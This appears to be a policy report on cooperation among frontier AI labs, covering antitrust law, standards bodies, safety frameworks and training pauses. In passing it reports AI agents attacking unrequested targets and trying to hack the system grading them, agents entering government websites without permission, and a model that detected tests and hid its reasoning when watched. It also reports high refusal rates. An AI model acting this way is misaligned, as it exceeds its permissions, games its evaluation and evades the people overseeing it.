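OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum helps fund independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and capabilities that worry them. Outsiders can't see how much the members share, or whether any of them has changed a model as a result. Neither Musk's AI company nor any startup has joined, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

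In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into ignoring their safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful.

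Each lab therefore learned how its models did on tests designed by others. But the labs tested only publicly available models, so customers would have been exposed to any dangerous flaw for months before the labs found it. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests that the labs may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Musk proposed that labs test one another's models before release. That would catch problems earlier, but it would also show each lab what its rivals were about to sell.

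### A common opponent

Rivals cooperate more readily against a common threat. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chinese competitors were doing this with American models, against the companies' terms of service.

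Each company sees only the requests that reach its own models, so it may miss a campaign spread across several companies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed information that companies could usefully pool, including details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, their patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

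Even this cooperation was limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He also said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in the gap between the cyber skills of closed and open-weight models, which went from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

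Stopping distillation also protects the labs' profits, and it doesn't require any of them to give a rival an advantage. The episode is therefore weak evidence that they would cooperate on precautions that would reduce their sales.

### A standards body without a government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it had been discussing Hassabis's proposal with Anthropic and Google since July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

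The labs first wanted federal oversight. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a FINRA-style regulator in July. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the White House, which 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes partly to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got any further involved.

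They now plan to go ahead alone, with what they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and 李 both rely on a report by the news site The Information, whose sources were anonymous. By these accounts, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
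- turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, though some members of the group doubt it has the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need. The people the group was discussing for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

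The labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had not announced a launch by early December. So far the talks have produced a plan but no standard, and the plan drops an important part of the FINRA model. The law generally requires stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. Labs would not have to join SAFA, and Stan notes that reports of the plan have not described any enforcement powers.

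Labs have also signed joint pledges. The White House accord of September 2026 commits signatories to working with "independent auditors", according to The Tribune's *Trump, tech giants sign self-policing AI pledge*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were among ten companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. When BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

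### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs can also cooperate through an outsider whom several of them trust. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access to a lab's internal systems, training and safety practices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this the first of three steps towards slowing down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

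In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has agreed the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

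METR now has people inside two competing labs, so it could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without passing on any secrets. This also lowers the labs' antitrust risk, because they wouldn't have to exchange sensitive information directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain restraint only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough, so a long delay in publishing could undermine that restraint.

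Redactions are a more awkward problem, because a reader can't judge whether a missing passage was a trade secret, something that would help an attacker, or merely embarrassing. It would help if evaluators could always publish their overall conclusion and state how much the lab had removed. Evaluators also need lab staff to speak freely, which may be harder at OpenAI now that it has fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

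Labs may also worry about who else will learn what evaluators see. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, is investigating how AI companies contain their agents and what they disclose about them. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the opinion blog AI Central, the FTC plans to compel testimony from the evaluator METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

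### Why sharing is usually lawful

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts have developed two ways of deciding which ones are illegal.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal *per se*, meaning automatically, and a court generally won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint project between rivals that gives customers a better or cheaper product can pass this test.

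If one lab discovers a trick that gets chatbots to explain how to make a poison and warns another lab, both can sell safer products, and neither has raised prices or held back a product. Felstead thinks most cooperation of this kind, including joint testing and sharing incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge.

The risk rises if labs also exchange prices, product plans or release dates. If one lab tells another that its next model won't be ready until June, the other may decide that it doesn't need to hurry either. Customers then wait longer for both models, even though the labs made no agreement. Testing a rival's unreleased model could reveal the same information, so labs doing this would need to limit who sees the results.

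Companies worry even about cooperation that is probably lawful, because the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and a lab that wins might still spend years in court.

Just Security argues that this uncertainty discourages even small exchanges. Researchers who want to discuss their work with someone at another lab need their lawyers' approval, which can take so long that they don't ask. The Justice Department and the FTC will give advice on a particular plan, but getting it often takes months. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. They have since asked for public comment on new ones, though guidelines wouldn't stop states or customers from suing.

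It is hard to know how much cooperation the law has prevented. Much of the evidence comes from the labs' public statements and their staff's off-the-record remarks, and a lab that would rather not help its competitors can use the law as an excuse. The Just Security article is by people who helped shape a bill that would create an exemption. The Forum's agreement and the 2025 cross-tests went ahead under existing law.

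### When labs agree to wait

Agreements to delay releases are legally riskier because they keep products off the market. But sometimes waiting works only if several labs do it. For example, Anthropic first released a preview of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, to trusted partners only. This made the model harder to misuse or distil, but the benefit would have been much smaller if a competitor had sold a similar model to the public.

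Government testing raises the same difficulty. A recent executive order asks companies to give officials 30 days to examine a new frontier model before release. A company might be willing to allow 90 days, but not if it would lose two months of sales to a rival that allowed only 30. Several companies could solve this by all promising 90 days, but a court might see this as an agreement to restrict output.

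The legal risk depends on how labs arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others should stop work on similar models until they have made them safe. They described four versions, and Felstead assesses each:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
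| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to stop whenever one of their models fails | High, because a court might find it automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, and stops if any lab's model fails | Lower, but one lab's failure still holds back another's products |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells labs when to stop | None for obeying it |

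OpenAI's charter shows how small the difference can be between acting alone and making an agreement with a competitor. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could lawfully drop out of the race on its own. But Felstead points out that it could hardly assist a competitor without that competitor's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that removes one of them from the market.

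A pause that rivals can trust is easier to attack in court. To earn that trust, the pause needs clear promises, inspections and a penalty for cheating. Felstead (2026) observes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were.

Labs could argue that courts should judge their pause under the rule of reason. Courts sometimes apply it to limits on output when they have little experience with that kind of arrangement or when an industry can't work without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules before they can sell tickets to a match. But the labs might still lose, because courts look mainly for benefits to competition. In a 1978 case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous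 work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Labs would have a better chance in court if they could show that waiting gave customers a more reliable product than if they argued that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead sees a possible difference between AI and engineering, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the labs. A court might therefore be more sympathetic, but few company lawyers would want to risk a lawsuit to test this.

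The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to joint research and to organisations that set standards. Courts judge their work by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The Act may help SAFA write testing standards, if SAFA qualifies, but it wouldn't cover an agreement between labs to hold back their products. Holland & Knight also warn that pacing agreements raise problems outside antitrust law, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders.

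### The proposed exemption

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would remove much of this doubt. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

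The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or help one another with certain serious risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with making weapons; attacks on critical infrastructure; and AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down. Self-improving AI also counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.

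The bill has several safeguards. If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. Companies that receive information must have controls to keep their staff from using it for anything else. Before a joint delay, companies must notify the Justice Department in writing, though they don't have to wait for approval. Even if the companies meant well, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. The attorney general might do this if a pause by American labs seemed likely to let a less careful foreign lab overtake them.

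The requirement that companies have no other substantial purpose could be hard to meet. A lab might want a pause both to prevent a disaster and to save money on the race, and a plaintiff would bring up the second reason. But if courts applied the test loosely, labs could use a safety concern as cover for an ordinary deal to compete less.

Felstead had suggested in 2025 that Congress might permit pauses through a process that was transparent, open to review and limited in time. The bill provides for Justice Department review, but it sets no time limit and keeps the companies' notices secret. Some secrecy makes sense, since a notice might describe a dangerous weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Congress could still require companies to announce that a joint delay exists and when it will end.

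Supporters have tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House version of the exemption with the Democrat George Whitesides, offered it in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported a similar attempt in the Senate. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the House has passed its version of the defence bill, and in late November lawmakers still hoped to pass a final one by the end of the year. The exemption was not yet law, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it.

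### Who would write the rules?

Amodei's September essay asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI believes labs can cooperate without a waiver, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Amodei and OpenAI may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Labs can probably write common tests under current law, but agreeing to slow development would be much riskier.

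Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or making it harder for others to compete. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has also objected that the leading firms would write rules that shut out smaller ones.

Rules can put small firms at a disadvantage without mentioning them. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, OpenAI would earn that back in a few hours at its recent revenue, but a startup with $100 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it. SAFA would also help decide which models count as "frontier" and who is qualified to audit them. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this would make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, to take part in setting the standards.

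AI Central makes a similar charge against the White House pledge. It argues that the companies promised only what they already do, so they would have little to change if Congress made the pledge law, while smaller developers would have to build everything from scratch. If that is right, the pledge also does little for safety. A rule that required the leading labs to do something new would be harder to dismiss as protection for them.

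Supporters have several answers. Just Security points out that the proposed exemption would cover developers of every size, and that small ones need it more because they don't belong to the Forum and can't afford lengthy legal reviews. The bill protects sharing information but not boycotts, so the big labs couldn't use it to agree not to deal with a competitor. SAFA might not affect small developers, since its standards would apply only to models above some level of capability. Its first round of evaluations isn't expected to include Meta or many open-weight developers.

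These answers deal better with the exemption than with the standards body. A developer that SAFA leaves out at first would save money, but it might have no say in rules it would have to follow later. Lehane says industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them. But Congress would probably base those safeguards on existing standards, which would still give the companies that wrote them an advantage.

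The critics have their own interests. Zuckerberg, who helped block the government-backed version, runs one of the richest companies in AI and argues that labs already have good reasons to move at a safe pace. But Cohere signed the Paris call, which commits companies to develop and follow common technical standards, so it seems to object less to shared rules than to its largest competitors writing them. SAFA could answer much of that objection by giving smaller developers and independent experts votes on its standards, but its founders have not yet decided who can be a member.

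## Will a lab hold back when its rivals do not?

A lab can slow down on its own, without an agreement or a legal opinion. In one of the earliest promises of this kind, OpenAI pledged in its 2018 Charter to drop out of the race and help a rival that was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would build AGI within two years.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and it would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to qualify. The clause is also hard to apply when several labs are only months apart, because it isn't obvious which one OpenAI should help. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they agree on common standards.

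### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers could together limit how much AI capability grows each year. They didn't, but several wrote safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

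Some frameworks let a company relax its precautions if a competitor doesn't take them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit that it was lowering its requirements, and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception from 2024, and Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

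A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by refusing to give dangerous help that anyone can already get from another company's model. But once one lab has weakened its safeguards, every other lab can make this argument. A threat to relax safeguards in response could in theory deter the first lab, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only if that lab minds its rivals becoming less careful, and a lab that mainly wants customers may not. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) treats OpenAI's clause as a sign that companies have written competitive pressure into their own rules.

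In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In June the company offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

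A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses a numerical example to make the case against stopping alone. Suppose a fast transition to very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and a 60% chance if someone else does. The chance is then 60% if Anthropic drops out, but 70% if it stays and has an even chance of leading.

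This assumes that the other labs would behave the same way without Anthropic. If its absence would ease the pressure on them and raise their chance of success to 70%, Anthropic would improve the odds by staying only if it were more likely than not to lead. If its example makes the other labs more careful, staying helps even when another lab leads. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is therefore about how it affects its competitors.

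### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders believe the company has a good effect on the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls its strategy a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, so competitors want to match them. Detailed reports about risk also help the public judge the whole industry. He writes that the aim is to show that careful development is possible, rather than to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

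The strategy works best for the leading company, which has the most influence over the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Amodei acknowledges this tension and adds that a company that isn't leading can still push others to improve, though less strongly. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees that as a reason for Anthropic not to lead, and also doubts that the hiring signal is always accurate. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its safety practices whether or not those practices influenced their decision, and the companies they turned down may then overestimate how much recruits care about safety.

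Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI published its own in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks, so later adopters may have been responding to that promise as well as to Anthropic's example. More recently, the race to the top succeeded again when OpenAI followed Anthropic within days in promising to admit embedded evaluators.

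Labs can also copy one another's exceptions. Three leading labs at some point reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. thezvi points out another weakness in relying on published documents. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 in addition to its own policy, but a less conscientious company could technically comply with such a law by publishing a report that reveals little.

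Competitors have been slower to copy restraint that delays their own work. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI delayed training and a release later that year, but it gave the behaviour of its own models as the reason, not Anthropic's example. The record fits a modest version of Amodei's claim, that competition for staff and reputation spreads practices that outsiders can see and that don't sacrifice much of a lab's lead.

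### OpenAI slows down first

In a July 2026 open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if that became necessary. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

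OpenAI did so the next month. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, cited its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. Its largest training run stayed paused longer while staff tested the new controls on smaller runs. Altman wrote that the industry needed shared standards but that OpenAI was acting independently for now.

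This is fairly strong evidence that a lab will sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the decision with Meta's acceleration. But OpenAI had just had an embarrassing accident, and further accidents could have hurt it more than a few weeks' delay. The pause also didn't settle whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez says outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

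### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, shortly after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because AI models were helping to build their successors. Amodei was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

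Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying those models to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wants outsiders to confirm that labs have taken enough time to make each model safe, but he doesn't want labs to halt training.

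The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. An evaluator can report how fast a lab is moving but doesn't slow it down, so Anthropic made no promise in the essay to slow down alone. It released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later.

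The other leaders' support was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to let evaluators in. OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, who had already suggested a standards body in July, backed the proposal too.

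Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk didn't commit to any policy when he wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. None of the four had promised to train models more slowly, and President Trump and Chinese state media both rejected the idea of a slowdown.

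OpenAI soon stopped again, pausing training of its most advanced models in the week of September 21 after revealing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. On September 28 it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). By the end of September, OpenAI had announced more delays than Anthropic, although Anthropic's chief executive had written the better-known essay.

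### Two statements on November 30

In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had moved the start for its next model from November to January. Amodei said it wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which is how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. No accident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

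As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay is meant to give people time to study the model first. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

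Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their statement a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety methods improved. They also proposed that developers be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability, and that the first test be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI made no new promise to pause. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

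OpenAI suggested setting the levels with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, and other tests. It also agreed to publish its perplexity figures, although competitors could learn from them. This would give labs a common measure, but a poor one for checking on one another. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on private code, so nobody else can reproduce them.

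The two proposals differ mainly in who would enforce them. Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers stop a model. Altman and Brockman want the labs to share standards, but don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Both proposals would bind competitors too, which suggests that neither lab expected to hold back alone for long.

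### How much time did the delay buy?

Six weeks is a long time by the industry's standards. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese developers. A lab with a three-month lead would lose about half of it if it made no progress for six weeks.

But Anthropic postponed only the start of one training run. Researchers who keep working during the delay can use what they learn in that run, and other labs don't have to wait.

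To see what the 14-day rule might achieve, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how such waits would affect the arrival of superintelligence:

| Wait before using each new model for capability research | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

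A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The delay is still limited, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day waiting period delays progress by only about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If only one lab waited, the delay would probably be even shorter, since a close rival could use its own newest model immediately.

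Anthropic had also been speeding up. METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, a lab that stopped completely for six weeks would, after six more, be where its old pace would have taken it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company told investors only that it "may imminently" do so.

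Google showed no sign of waiting. It released four Gemini 4 models between October and November 18, and one of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google must have started work on these models well before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases don't show that Google took advantage of it. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A lab can keep launching products during a training delay, so its rivals' customers may not notice the delay for months.

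Outsiders also can't easily check that Anthropic gave anything up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

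Anthropic had told investors in an October 26 document that it had postponed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. This is better evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement to investors could bring legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. METR's embedded staff might be able to compare the original schedule with what happened, which would be more convincing than either the essay or the investor document.

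### Critics and Anthropic's defence

Some critics see the essays as marketing. Anthropic first described the delay to investors as a business risk, then presented it to the public as leadership on safety 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose almost 16% on the day of the second essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of it. Anthropic was joining a major stock index at that day's close, so funds that follow the index had to buy the shares.

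The suspicion predates the share sale. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to get rules that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. But the article also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who argues that sincerity makes matters worse, because if people who are truly worried about AI still build it, everyone else will feel entitled to build it too.

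In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the leading company decide how the industry should slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has nearly the opposite worry. According to Freedom Bunker, he told readers that Amodei writes pages about keeping AI under control but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

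Alberto reports that some other critics of Amodei's September essay took it as promotion for the coming share sale, while others thought that pacing was not nearly enough and that development should stop altogether.

Anthropic argues in its defence that how dangerous AI is depends on how developers build it. Amodei argues that if careful companies stayed out, people would lose the benefits of AI or leave it in the hands of authoritarian governments. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its principles. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, and that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. The delays to Mythos and to pretraining support the claim that Anthropic will accept some losses, but they don't show that it would accept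 falling behind.

thezvi welcomes many of the proposals but asks how Anthropic would discover that it couldn't build AI safely, since the essay gives little reason to think that it can. The blogger also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His objection about authoritarian states would no longer apply, but his belief in the benefits of AI might still lead him to refuse.

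Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any slowdown within the United States would last long enough to make superintelligent AI reliably safe. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, expects that work to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. The project would prefer that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American labs would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

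## How has rivalry between the United States and China changed research?

American and Chinese researchers still write many AI papers together, but joint work is a shrinking share of what each country publishes. Political tension has caused some of the decline. Chinese science has also grown so much that researchers there need foreign partners less.

### Joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, according to a Georgetown University count reported in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Growth had slowed well before then. Joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI papers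 from 2000 to 2025, and Marina Zhang told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that US-Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019.

The most recent count covers only the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 of the meeting's 5,290 papers (2.7%) had authors at institutions in both the United States and China.

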